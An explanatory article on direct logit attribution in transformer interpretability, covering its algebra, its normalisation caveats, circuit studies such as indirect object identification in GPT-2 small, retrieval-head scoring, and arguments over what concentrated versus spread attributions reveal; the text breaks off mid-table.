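# Concentrated and Spread Direct Logit Attribution: What Each Shows About a Transformer's Mechanism

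## How a transformer's output is divided among its parts

Direct logit attribution (DLA) is a technique from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained neural networks. A language model gives every candidate next word a score, and DLA splits that score into one amount for each internal part of the model, counting only what that part writes directly to the output. DLA takes little compute because it needs only one run of the model.

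Direct logit attribution (DLA) results tend towards one of two patterns. In concentrated attribution, a few parts, often late in the model, account for most of the score. In spread attribution, hundreds or thousands of parts each account for a small share. Researchers disagree about what either pattern reveals about how the model reached its answer, and much of the disagreement stems from what DLA adds up and what it leaves out.

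### The residual stream and what writes to it

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers, depending on the model's size. This vector starts a running sum at the token's position. Each layer computes something from these sums and adds its result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and the layers pass information through it.

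Attention heads move information from one position to another. To determine where to read from, a head forms a query vector at the current position and takes its dot product (the sum of the products of matching entries) with a key vector from each position up to that point. It turns the results into weights that sum to one, called the head's attention pattern. The head then uses these weights to average value vectors from the same positions, and multiplies the average by an output matrix to produce the information it adds to the stream.

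GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019 that interpretability researchers still use heavily, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each. Software usually concatenates the results of a layer's heads and multiplies them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to multiplying each head's result by its own block of the matrix and adding up the products, so each head's contribution to the output can be calculated separately.

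A multilayer perceptron (MLP) block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The nonlinear function's outputs are the activations of the block's neurons. Each neuron contributes a fixed vector scaled by its activation, and the block's output is the sum of these contributions. An analyst can therefore treat the block as one component or treat each of its thousands of neurons as a separate component.

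The final component is the unembedding, a matrix with one vector for each token in the vocabulary. A token's score, called its logit, is the dot product of its vector with the final residual stream after normalisation. The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and scales the results into probabilities. The model predicts the next token using only the residual stream at the last position, which limits what DLA can measure.

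### From a sum to a list of contributions

Let h be the final residual stream at the last position. Because components only ever add to the stream, h is a plain sum:

h = c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

Here c₀ is the embedding of the last token and every other c is the output of one head or one MLP block. In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) write out this sum layer by layer and, ignoring normalisation, take its dot product with the unembedding vector of the token of interest. The dot product with a sum equals the sum of the dot products, so the logit is a sum of one number per component.

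Normalisation spoils this a little. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm:

LN(h) = γ ⊙ (h − mean(h)) / σ(h) + β

Here γ and β are learned vectors, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and the mean and standard deviation σ are taken over the entries of h. (RMSNorm, common in newer models, does not subtract the mean.) Subtracting the mean and multiplying by γ both distribute over a sum, but dividing by σ does not, because σ depends on all the components at once.

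DLA gets around the problem by recording σ during the model's run and treating it as a constant from then on. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) states the assumption in its usual form: with σ fixed at its forward-pass value, the final LayerNorm becomes linear in the components and their contributions add. Writing u(t) for the unembedding vector of token t, the contribution of component i is

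DLAᵢ(t) = u(t) · [γ ⊙ (cᵢ − mean(cᵢ))] / σ

The contributions of all components, plus the constant u(t) · β, sum to the model's own logit, so any implementation can be checked by comparing the two. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studies how three models of three to four billion parameters pick up made-up labels from examples in the prompt. In that paper, the summed contributions of all heads and MLP blocks match the model's logit to within 0.05 nats, where a nat is one unit on the natural-logarithm scale that logits use.

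The same algebra can also split a head's contribution by source token, because the head's output is a weighted sum over the positions it attends to. Zeng and colleagues use this to study prompts in which a system instruction ("answer in English") conflicts with a user instruction ("answer in French"). They sum each head's contributions from each instruction, find the heads where the user instruction contributes more than the system instruction, and rescale the value vectors in those heads. In their controlled tests, compliance with the system instruction rose from under 18% to as much as 92%.

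### Why analysts compare two tokens

Most applications of DLA compare two tokens, t and t′. The analyst replaces u(t) in the formula with u(t) − u(t′), and the contributions then add up to the difference between the tokens' logits, again with a constant from β.

A single logit means little by itself, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. A token's log-probability is its logit minus a term shared by the whole vocabulary. That term cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from another, so the difference between two logits equals the difference between the corresponding log-probabilities. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) gives this as its reason for using the logit difference. The same cancellation applies to each component's contribution. In *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026), which breaks DLA down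 further into learned features, an offset common to all tokens cancels when measuring the margin between two tokens.

As an example, a toy model with five components completes the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The figures below are invented, and the embedding and β contribute nothing in this model.

| Component | To "Mary" | To "John" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
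| Early MLP block | +0.6 | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| Head A | +3.0 | +0.6 | +2.4 |
| Head B | +2.1 | +0.5 | +1.6 |
| Head C | −1.6 | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| Late MLP block | +6.0 | +5.9 | +0.1 |
| Sum | 10.1 | 7.1 | 3.0 |

The late MLP block contributes the most to Mary's logit, 6.0 out of 10.1. It adds nearly as much to John's logit, so it contributes only 0.1 to the difference between the two. Heads A and B together contribute 4.0 to the difference, which is more than the total, and head C reduces it by 1.2 because it lowers Mary's logit more than it lowers John's.

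The choice of rival token can hide part of what a component does. Perhaps the late MLP block raises the logits of Mary and John about equally because a name fits at this point in the sentence. This would help the model predict a name, and the block's measured contribution would be large against a rival such as "table" but almost zero against John.

### What freezing the scale costs

The components' contributions add up exactly to the logit, but removing a component's output from the final residual stream would not necessarily lower the logit by the amount of its contribution.

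That amount is the component's direct effect, the part of its influence that reaches the output without passing through any later component. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, compute it by subtracting the component's output c from the final stream, normalising afresh and comparing:

direct effect of c = u(t) · LN(h) − u(t) · LN(h − c)

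In the second term, σ is computed from the reduced stream h − c, so it differs from the σ that DLA held fixed. If removing head A from the toy model's final stream lowers σ from 10 to 9, the smaller divisor raises the sum of the remaining contributions to the logit difference from 0.6 to 0.67. The difference therefore falls by 2.33, slightly less than the 2.40 that DLA gave. The error is much larger for Mary's logit alone, where the remaining contributions rise from 7.1 to 7.9, so the logit falls by 2.2 rather than the 3.0 that DLA gave.

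For each attention head of GPT-2 small, Baroni and colleagues compared DLA with the direct effect on the logit of the correct next token, using 1,000 real-text sequences of 512 tokens each. The average gap was 49% of the average direct effect, with a confidence interval from 30% to 66%. The gap was zero in a version of the model that they fine-tuned with constants in place of σ, which shows that the normalisation causes it. The 49% figure applies to single logits. The error should be smaller for a logit difference, because the part common to both tokens cancels, which usually leaves less for the rescaling to act on.

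DLA divides up the value of a logit, which can differ from the effect of removing a component. Suppose two components write exactly the same vector and nothing else writes at all. DLA credits each with half of the logit (ignoring β). But if either is removed, normalisation rescales the other to the same length and the logit does not change, so the direct effect of each is zero. *READ* (2026), a paper on attribution in video models, explains this geometrically. Projecting onto the plain output weights decomposes the logit's value, but the logit is sensitive only to the part of that direction perpendicular to the stream. The parallel part, which does not affect the logit, amounted to 32–44% of the readout direction in the model the paper examines.

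### Changing a component and rerunning the model

Everything so far happens at the end of the model, but a head's output also enters the calculations of every later layer. Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, writes the logits as W(a + R(a)), where W is the unembedding, a is the head's output and R(a) is what the subsequent computation adds. Taken literally, R(a) includes much that later layers would have written whatever the head did, so measuring the head's effect requires a comparison. The total effect is the whole change in the model's output when a is changed and everything downstream is recomputed. It may be larger or smaller than the direct effect, or have the opposite sign.

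Ablation, the crudest way to change a component, replaces its output with something uninformative to see what the model loses. The obvious replacement is zero, but Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that zeros gave noisy results in GPT-2 small, perhaps because later parts rely on a component's average output as a constant. They instead used the component's average output over a reference set of prompts. This removes only the information that varies across the set, so the choice of set determines what is removed. A third option is to use the component's output on another input.

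In activation patching, the experimenter runs the model on a prompt that yields the right answer and a corrupted prompt that does not, copies one component's activation from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes. The result is easier to interpret when the prompts are well matched. Gao and Gao use prompts that have identical tokens except inside one span, so any difference between the runs must originate there. Patching needs a separate pass for each component, which takes a lot of compute when there are many components. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the same quantity for all components at once.

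A circuit is a subset of the model's components and their connections that a researcher claims carries out a particular behaviour. To run a circuit alone, Wang and colleagues ablate everything outside it and read the logits the circuit produces.

### From the logit lens to circuits in real models

DLA grew out of the logit lens, a simpler technique from 2020. The lens applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding to the residual stream after an intermediate layer, as if the model stopped there, and shows which tokens score highest at that depth. It decodes the sum of all contributions up to that layer, whereas DLA measures the contribution of a single component. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, DLA identifies the components that write the answer, while the lens locates the layer where the answer becomes visible.

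*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens fails to give plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and that even where it seems to work, different layers may represent the same feature differently. Direct logit attribution has some of the same problem because it also reads early outputs through weights that the model applies only to the final residual stream. An early component that writes in a form meant for the next layer could therefore score close to zero.

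Elhage and colleagues worked out the algebra in 2021 for toy transformers with at most two layers and no MLP blocks, ignoring normalisation. They expanded the product of matrices that makes up such a model into a sum with one term for each path from input to output. The shortest path goes directly from the embedding to the unembedding and can only capture which token tends to follow which, as "Obama" follows "Barack". In a one-layer model, every other path passes through a single head, so a list of direct contributions accounts for the logits completely. With two layers, heads can feed other heads. Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, depend on this, and the 2021 work found them only in models with at least two attention layers. In models with two or more layers, a list of direct contributions can therefore leave out part of how the model works.

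The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the next step as part of a broader movement in which researchers first looked for circuits in image models and then in language models. The best-known early result on language is the circuit that Wang and colleagues described in 2022.

### How GPT-2 small finishes the sentence about Mary and John

The task is indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a reader expects "Mary", the indirect object, which appears once, rather than "John", the subject, which appears twice. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of them, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average logit difference was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about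 35 to 1. The right name had an average probability of 49%, with the rest divided among all other tokens in the vocabulary.

Three steps are enough to solve the task: finding the names, discarding any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one left over. Wang and colleagues propose a circuit that follows this outline with 26 attention heads in seven classes.

The first step is to detect the repetition. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend back to the first "John" and write a signal that the name has occurred before, and where. Induction heads produce the same result indirectly. Earlier in the network, previous-token heads have copied information about the first "John" into the stream of the word after it, "went". The induction heads at the second "John" match on that information and attend to "went". In the textbook case, an induction head would then raise the logit of "went"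 as the next word. Here its output instead serves as a pointer to the first "John", which surprised the researchers.

All this information is in the residual stream at the second "John", but the model makes its prediction at the final "to". S-inhibition heads (S for subject) move the information to that final position. They attend from there mostly to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51. Their output enters the queries of later heads and turns those heads' attention away from John.

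Wang and colleagues distinguished two signals in the output of the S-inhibition heads: a token signal (avoid "John") and a position signal (avoid the position where "John" first appeared). To measure the effect of each, they patched in these heads' outputs from sentences in which one or both signals were inverted. The logit difference was approximately 2.31 times the position signal plus 0.99 times the token signal, with each signal counted as +1 when correct and −1 when inverted. Inverting only the position signal lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, which means the model now favoured "John".

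Name-mover heads, which also act at the final "to", perform the last step. With attention to John suppressed, they put an average attention weight of 0.59 on "Mary" and copy that name to the output. To test whether these heads copy names in general, the researchers passed name tokens through the heads' value and output matrices and checked whether the same name was among the top five tokens. It was in more than 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head.

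The last two of the seven classes are negative name movers and backup name movers. Negative name movers lower the logit of the name they attend to, like head C in the toy model. Backup name movers take over when the regular name movers are removed.

*Interpretability in the Wild* acknowledges gaps in its account, which covers only attention heads. It left out the MLP blocks after early trials in which the model still performed well with any single block except the first knocked out. With every MLP block after the first knocked out together, however, the model could no longer do the task. Which heads count as part of the circuit is also partly a matter of convention. The eight backup heads are those above a 2% threshold that the paper calls arbitrary, and an earlier workshop version counted 28 heads in the circuit instead of 26. Run alone, the circuit reproduces 87% of the model's logit difference.

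Researchers still use the task, though interest in GPT-2 small for its own sake has faded. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it to study why the model fails on some prompts, and reports an accuracy of 79.7%. The gap from the 99.3% reported in 2022 probably reflects a stricter test, in which "Mary" must score higher than every other token, not just "John".

### Which of these heads a direct method can find

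Wang and colleagues located every class of head in this chain, including those at the end, with path patching rather than DLA. They introduced path patching for this purpose, as an intervention that follows one head's influence along a chosen route.

Path patching starts from two prompts, the original and a version with three unrelated names in place of Mary, John and John. The experimenter records all activations on both, then reruns the original with one attention head's output replaced by its output on the three-name version and every other head frozen at its recorded output on the original. Any change at a chosen receiver must then come from that head without passing through another head. In a final run, the experimenter inserts the changed receiver value, recomputes everything after it, and measures the logit difference.

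The researchers started with the final residual stream as the receiver and worked backwards, using each class they found as a source of receivers for the next search. Head numbers below give the layer first and count from zero.

| Class | Heads | Where they write | Receiver that exposed them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | final stream |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | final stream |
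| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final "to" | final stream, with the name movers knocked out |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | queries of the name movers |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 3.0; more weakly 0.10 | second "John" | values of the S-inhibition heads (0.10: their keys) |
| Induction | 5.5, 6.9; more weakly 5.8, 5.9 | second "John" | values of the S-inhibition heads (5.8, 5.9: their keys) |
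| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | keys of the induction heads |

To find out what the name movers do, Wang and colleagues then projected their outputs onto the unembedding. They took the dot product of each head's output with the unembedding vector of each of the two names and plotted it against the head's attention to that name. The more a name mover attends to a name, the more it writes in that name's direction, with a correlation above 0.81. This is the DLA projection without the normalisation scale, which they omitted because including it was complicated and produced similar plots.

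None of the seven classes was found with DLA, although it could have led to two of them. Name movers and negative name movers write names directly to the output, so they should appear near the top and bottom, respectively, of a table of direct contributions. Path patching and DLA may not agree exactly, because path patching compares a head's output with its output on another prompt, whereas DLA counts the whole output. Path patching also lets MLP blocks recompute, so it counts an influence that runs through a later MLP block as direct, and DLA does not.

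The backup heads are a harder case because they also write at the final position but had little direct effect in the intact model. The researchers noticed them only after removing the name movers.

Path patching was needed for the other classes of head. S-inhibition heads write at the final "to", so DLA gives them an entry, but the entry measures only how far their output favours one name over the other when projected onto the unembedding. These heads mainly affect the prediction by changing the name movers' queries. Duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads write to the streams at the second "John" and at "went". DLA divides up only the stream at the final "to", so it has no term for what these heads write.

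## The view that a few large contributions locate the mechanism

When a few components account for most of a logit difference, the analyst may seem to have found the mechanism behind the answer. The best case for this view combines an argument from arithmetic with experiments on the components that DLA identifies.

### From an exact sum to a short list

Once the analyst fixes σ, DLA's contributions sum exactly to the logit difference, so if ten components supply 90% of it, everything else in the model supplies only 10% on net. Other measurements that take little compute lack this property. An attention pattern shows where a head reads but not what it writes, and the effects of ablating components one at a time need not add up to the model's output.

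The final residual stream is also a bottleneck, since the model predicts the next token from it alone. If a few components supply nearly all of the net difference, most of the model's preference for one token over the other reached the output through them. Those components are therefore a good place to start tracing the computation backwards.

The search takes little compute even in a large model. Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, has 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads and an MLP block, for a total of 5,200 components. Patching them all takes 5,200 runs for every pair of prompts, while DLA takes one. The analyst can then run the more compute-intensive tests on only the top contributors. *AtP* (2024), a paper on attribution patching, defends fast screening on the same grounds, because researchers usually care about a small set of top contributors, and verifying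 those takes far less compute than testing every component.

*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) illustrates the two stages in a model that places digits in a Sudoku-style grid. Certain heads gather information about one region of the grid, such as a band of three columns. Projecting these heads' outputs onto the unembedding showed that they lower the logits of digits already present in the region and raise those of digits still missing. In a test of this interpretation, mean-ablating a head assigned to columns 4–6 shifted the target logits by 1.43 and the control logits by only −0.17.

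The arithmetic doesn't guarantee that contributions will be concentrated, so the view also needs an empirical premise. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) states a widely used version, that a model behaviour "often corresponds to a sparse set of components". The paper gives this as the reason component attribution is useful for localising behaviour, and it counts ablation, activation patching and DLA as component attribution methods. It does not argue for the premise there.

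DeepMind's researchers base only modest claims on this premise. They say component attribution takes few resources and gives medium confidence, compared with low confidence for probing, which trains a classifier on a model's activations. They caution that a result holds by default only for the prompt studied, and that anything more general needs a large set of prompts. They concede that the circuits found so far are messy and often not very faithful, perhaps because a sparse set explains some of a behaviour while "a long tail of slightly helpful components" also contributes. They also think interpretability is very far from providing the confidence a safety case would require.

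### Multiple-choice answers in Chinchilla

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at DeepMind had found such a tail two years earlier, in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023). They applied DLA to Chinchilla at a time when most circuit research used models hundreds of times smaller. They studied questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark whose subjects range from high-school biology to professional accounting, and asked how the model gets from the text of the right answer to its letter. When required to give the letter, a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla scored 26%, about the same as guessing, while the 70-billion-parameter model scored 68%.

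The researchers used 128 prompts from six topics that the model handled well. They took each component's contribution to the correct letter's logit and subtracted its average contribution to the logits of A, B, C and D. This extends the logit difference to four candidates, so a component that raises all four logits equally scores zero.

Of the 5,200 components, 45 (32 heads and 13 MLP blocks) supplied 80% of the summed positive contributions, and many small contributors supplied the rest. The sum excludes components with consistently negative contributions, so the 80% is not a share of the net score, and a different way of counting could make the result look more or less concentrated.

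They then tested all 45 components together. They ran the model on one question, replaced the activations of these components with those from a second question with a different correct letter, and checked whether the model now gave the second question's letter. It mostly did. The patched model recovered most of the accuracy and most of the loss (a measure of how improbable the model finds the right letter) that it achieves when it runs on the second question normally. Lieberum and colleagues describe this as almost all of the model's performance. Patching fewer than 1% of the components was therefore enough to transfer the choice of letter from one question to another, which is strong evidence that DLA had found components the model uses to choose the letter.

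The same experiment supported the ranking within the 45 much less strongly. When the researchers patched the components one at a time, total effect tracked direct effect "only somewhat". The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, which the researchers could not satisfactorily explain. They suggested that later components might reduce logits that are too strong, or that fixing the normalisation scale might distort the direct effects. One head in layer 24 had a small direct effect but a very large total effect. It passes information about the correct answer's text to other heads, which use it to find the right letter.

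Lieberum and colleagues warn that direct effects can produce false positives, because a later component may cancel an earlier one's output. To guard against this, they considered keeping only the components that also have a high total effect. They decided against it because total effects varied widely between prompts and were negative for almost every component when the correct answer was B. They could not explain why the effects were negative for B.

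The short list led to findings about how the model works. Among the 32 heads, the researchers identified a group that attends from the final position to the correct letter and raises its logit. They compressed these heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without hurting performance on ordinary questions, and the compressed space seemed to represent something like "the Nth item in a list". When they replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss. The list-position explanation was therefore partly right, and DLA could not have supplied it without the later work on attention.

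A follow-up, *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), studied three smaller open models, one each from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families. Projecting onto the vocabulary showed that a sparse set of attention heads in later layers raises the score of the chosen letter. Activation patching, however, traced the choice itself to between one and three middle layers. In the Olmo model, which has 32 layers, patching the stream after layer 24 changed which letter the model predicted, while layers 26 and 29 raised that letter's score the most. Wiegreffe and colleagues call the methods complementary. In these models, the large contributors raise the score of an answer that the model has largely determined before most of them act.

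### Finding retrieval heads by what they write

Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) give the most thorough recent defence of direct contributions in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*. They looked for the attention heads that let a model answer a question from one sentence in a long text. The standard test hides a short statement containing the answer (the "needle") in unrelated text (the "haystack").

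In 2025, Wu and colleagues proposed finding such heads by token matching. A head scores when the token it attends to most is inside the needle and is the one the model generates. This works when the model copies its answer directly, but it misses a head that attends to "Eiffel Tower" and writes in the direction of "Yuki", the person the question is about. On NoLiMa, a benchmark of questions that need this kind of inference, the top head's token-matching score was 0.03, compared with 0.97 on literal copying.

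Logit-Contribution Scoring (LOCOS) measures what a head writes. At a step where the model produces a correct answer token y, the contribution that a head makes from source position j is

φⱼ = u(y) · (αⱼ W_O vⱼ)

Here αⱼ is the head's attention weight on position j, vⱼ is the value vector there, W_O is the head's output matrix and u(y) is the unembedding vector of y. This is DLA split by source token, with the final normalisation left out. Gema and colleagues treat the normalisation as rescaling all heads by roughly the same factor at a given step, which would leave their ranking unchanged.

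LOCOS then contrasts the needle with the rest of the text. For a needle of n tokens in a context of N tokens, the score at each step is

score = Σ φⱼ (inside the needle) − [n / (N − n)] · Σ φⱼ (outside the needle)

The factor n / (N − n) scales the outside total down to what a stretch of text as long as the needle would contribute on average. A head that favours the answer equally from every position, perhaps because the word is common, scores about zero. A head's final score is its average over all correct answer steps.

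In the paper's made-up example, a 12-token needle sits in a 3,000-token context. The head contributes 4.7 to the answer's logit from the needle and 58.3 from everywhere else. LOCOS scales the outside contribution down to 12 tokens, which gives 0.23, and subtracts it from 4.7, so the head scores about 4.5. LOCOS therefore ranks the head highly even though most of its direct contribution comes from outside the needle. Results for LOCOS support this refined use of DLA, and a plain table of total contributions could rank the heads quite differently.

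### What happens when the top heads go

Gema and colleagues tested six models: Qwen3 at 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Gemma-3 at 12 and 27 billion, and OLMo-3.1 at 32 billion. They ablated the top-scoring heads by replacing each head's query with an average query, which makes its attention nearly uniform. They then measured ROUGE-L, which scores the overlap between the generated and correct answers from 0 to 1, on 800 NoLiMa trials that they had not used to score the heads. Without ablation, Qwen3-8B scored 0.401.

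| How the ablated heads were chosen (Qwen3-8B) | ROUGE-L, 5 heads ablated | ROUGE-L, 50 heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| LOCOS | 0.321 | 0.000 |
| Token matching, scored on literal retrieval | 0.406 | 0.292 |
| Token matching, scored on NoLiMa | 0.428 | 0.337 |

Ablating random heads left ROUGE-L between 0.358 and 0.402. Ablating the heads selected by LOCOS produced the steepest decline in all six models. By the time 50 heads were ablated, ROUGE-L had fallen close to zero in five models and to 0.077 in the sixth, Qwen3-32B. Recall of facts from training and simple arithmetic stayed near their usual levels, so the ablation had not just damaged the models generally.

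To test how much of this success comes from measuring what heads write, Gema and colleagues kept the contrast between needle and surroundings but replaced φⱼ with the attention weight αⱼ alone. With 50 heads ablated, this attention-only version left ROUGE-L at 0.148 on Qwen3-8B and 0.346 on Qwen3-32B, and LOCOS lowered both scores clearly further. The two methods were comparable on Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1. On Gemma-3-27B, the attention-only version did more damage, taking ROUGE-L to 0.118 with 20 heads ablated, against 0.369 for LOCOS. The contrast between positions seems to account for much of LOCOS's success, and Gema and colleagues conclude that projecting onto the answer mainly makes the method more reliable across models.

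### Is the test circular?

LOCOS selects heads for writing towards the correct answer, so ablating them removes support for that answer almost by definition. Performance might collapse even if the heads retrieved nothing from the needle.

Gema and colleagues answer this objection by ablating heads from the bottom of the ranking. In every model, the 50 lowest-scoring heads have negative scores, which the researchers interpret to mean that these heads contribute to the answer mainly from outside the needle. They state that these heads' absolute contributions are as large as those of the top heads. If removing any strong support for the answer were enough to cause a collapse, ablating the bottom heads should cause one too, but ROUGE-L stayed near its baseline, as it did after ablating random heads.

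This control weakens the objection but does not fully answer it. As the paper's algebra shows, a head can also score below zero by reading the needle and writing against the answer, and removing such a head should, if anything, help the model. The type of ablation also matters, because an average query spreads a head's attention across the text but leaves its values and output matrix intact. This should disable a head that depends on finding the needle, but a head that already draws on the whole text could work much as before.

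Results on other benchmarks are a better reply, because the researchers did not use answers from those benchmarks to select the heads. Ablating the top 50 LOCOS heads lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, where questions combine facts from several paragraphs, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, where the model follows an object through a story. Ablating random heads changed either score by at most 0.05. The effect was less consistent across models. Across six models and two benchmarks, ablating LOCOS heads lowered accuracy by at least 0.10 in eight of twelve cases. On MuSiQue, ablating the token-matching heads lowered the scores of both Gemma-3 models and OLMo-3.1 more than ablating the LOCOS heads did.

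### Late layers and the limits of a ranking

In four of the six models, the highest-scoring heads are close to the output. In Qwen3-8B, for example, the top ten groups of heads are all in layers 29 to 34 of 36. This pattern could be an artifact of the measurement, because a direct projection captures most of what a late head does but can underestimate an early head's effect when later layers transform its output.

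Gema and colleagues checked this in Gemma-3-27B with the tuned lens, which learns a linear correction for each layer so that the layer's residual stream predicts the model's final output. The high scores remained in layers 35 to 60, and the only new high-scoring heads in earlier layers were two in layer 11. Because the correction is linear, the tuned lens still misses any head whose output becomes useful only after an MLP block has processed it.

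Activation patching can detect such heads, so the researchers ran it on Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. They removed or scrambled the needle, restored one head's activation from the intact prompt, and measured how much the correct answer gained relative to its strongest competitor. The top ten heads by this measure were also in the upper layers, 22 to 35 in Qwen3-8B and 35 to 45 in Gemma-3-12B. Patching takes roughly a hundred times as much compute as LOCOS, so they tried it on only these two models.

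The two methods pick heads at largely similar depths, but mostly not the same heads. Their top-ten lists share two heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. LOCOS also picks several heads in the first layer of Gemma-3-12B that patching does not. Later layers may cancel what these heads write, which would make their LOCOS scores misleading. Or several heads may do the same job in parallel, so that changing one has little effect. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

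For this reason, Gema and colleagues describe their top heads as a "collectively causal retrieval circuit" and decline to call them individually decisive. They ablated heads in groups. Removing the first five from Qwen3-8B lowered ROUGE-L by about a fifth, and the score had reached zero by the fiftieth. This shows that performance depends on at least some of these heads, but others among the fifty may contribute nothing.

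### What the view claims and what it concedes

The view concerns a set of components, for a particular kind of prompt and a particular choice of rival tokens. It claims that the largest direct contributors are where the model writes its preference into the output, and that intervening on them together will change the answer far more than intervening on the same number of randomly chosen components. DLA identifies only a candidate set, which an intervention has to confirm.

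Ablating the highest-ranked heads sometimes has little effect. In *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability* (2026), ablating the six heads with the strongest projection towards a classifier's decision lowered its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from about 0.91 by 0.009 for one group of cases and 0.015 for the other. This does not contradict LOCOS, because six heads are far fewer than fifty.

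Even on this view, there may be no single head worth singling out, and the list of large contributors can omit important components. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) examines why models write the wrong sign in mathematics. The best single attention head had less than 7% of the effect of ablating the MLP blocks together, and removing it corrected none of the errors. Some late heads in a Gemma model had a direct contribution of zero, but ablating them still changed the result because they act through later MLP blocks. A concentrated attribution therefore locates the group of components that write the final answer, but it doesn't show how much each one matters or which earlier components determine what they write.

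## The view that direct contributions show only the last step

A component can determine a model's answer entirely through its effect on other components. Direct logit attribution (DLA) measures only what each component contributes directly to the answer's logit, so such a component scores zero however much the answer depends on it. People who hold this view conclude that even a perfectly concentrated attribution describes only the end of the computation.

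### A two-step model

Suppose two heads give a model a preference of 3 logits for "Mary" over "John". The early head detects that "John" has occurred twice and writes a signal of strength s = 1 in a direction e of the residual stream. The late head reads the strength of that signal and writes 3s in another direction, v. Let u be Mary's unembedding vector minus John's, with e · u = 0 and v · u = 1. Ignoring normalisation and everything else in the stream, the logit difference is

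u · (s e + 3s v) = 0 + 3s = 3

DLA assigns 0 to the early head and 3 to the late head. Ablating the late head lowers the logit difference by 3. Ablating the early head also lowers it by 3, because s becomes 0 and the late head then writes nothing. The two reductions add up to 6, twice the logit difference, because both heads are necessary for the whole difference.

If the late head instead writes 3 whatever its input, DLA still gives 0 and 3, but ablating the early head doesn't change the logit. The two models work differently but have the same DLA table, so the table alone can't distinguish them. This is the strongest argument for the view, because it holds even though both tables show exactly what each head wrote.

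In GPT-2 small, the S-inhibition heads play roughly the part of the early head, since they act mainly by changing where the name movers attend. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026), a single-author preprint, gives a finer-grained example from a 12-layer model with the GPT-2 small architecture. Its components are single MLP neurons and single attention channels, where a channel is one of the 64 numbers that a head computes before its output matrix. The model continues a sentence about football with "have", and a diagram shows eighteen components behind that prediction. Only one of them, an attention channel in layer 1 (counting from zero), changes the prediction when it alone is removed from the intact model. "Have" is not among the 999 tokens that this channel promotes most. The channel feeds a neuron in layer 10, which feeds a neuron in layer 11 that promotes "have" above every other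 token. An analyst working from direct contributions would probably examine the layer 11 neuron first, but removing that neuron alone does not change the prediction.

### One cause, many writers

The toy model has one head at each step, but the number of heads at one step doesn't limit the number at the other.

Suppose the early head's signal feeds ten late heads that each add 0.3 to the logit difference. DLA now gives a spread attribution, with ten equal contributions of 0.3 and a score of zero for the early head. Ablating any one late head lowers the logit difference by 0.3, but ablating the early head lowers it by the full 3, because that head is the single upstream cause of the model's preference.

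In the reverse arrangement, ten early heads each write a signal of 0.1, and one late head adds the signals and writes three times the total. DLA attributes all 3 logits to the late head, so the attribution is as concentrated as possible, but the preference depends on ten separate inputs.

| Toy model | DLA pattern | Cost of ablating one early head | Cost of ablating one late head |
|---|---|---|---|
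| One early head, one late head | Concentrated | 3 | 3 |
| One early head, ten late heads | Spread | 3 | 0.3 |
| Ten early heads, one late head | Concentrated | 0.3 | 3 |

The drop of 0.3 in the last row assumes that the late head responds in proportion to its input. If an MLP neuron with a threshold replaced the head, single ablations could mislead too. Removing one signal would not change the output of a neuron that fires fully on any five of the ten, but it would reduce the output to zero for a neuron that fires only when all ten are present.

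So the spread of contributions at the output and the spread of causes behind them can, in principle, vary independently. Oskin provides some evidence that they do in trained models. For each prediction, Oskin counts the direct writers, meaning the largest direct contributors needed to reach 90% of the net total. He then traces the components that supply those writers' inputs, then the components that supply those, and so on until no new ones appear. The trace includes attention channels but doesn't follow their inputs. The figures below are medians over predictions.

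| Model | Direct writers | All components traced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M parameters) | 81 | 984 |
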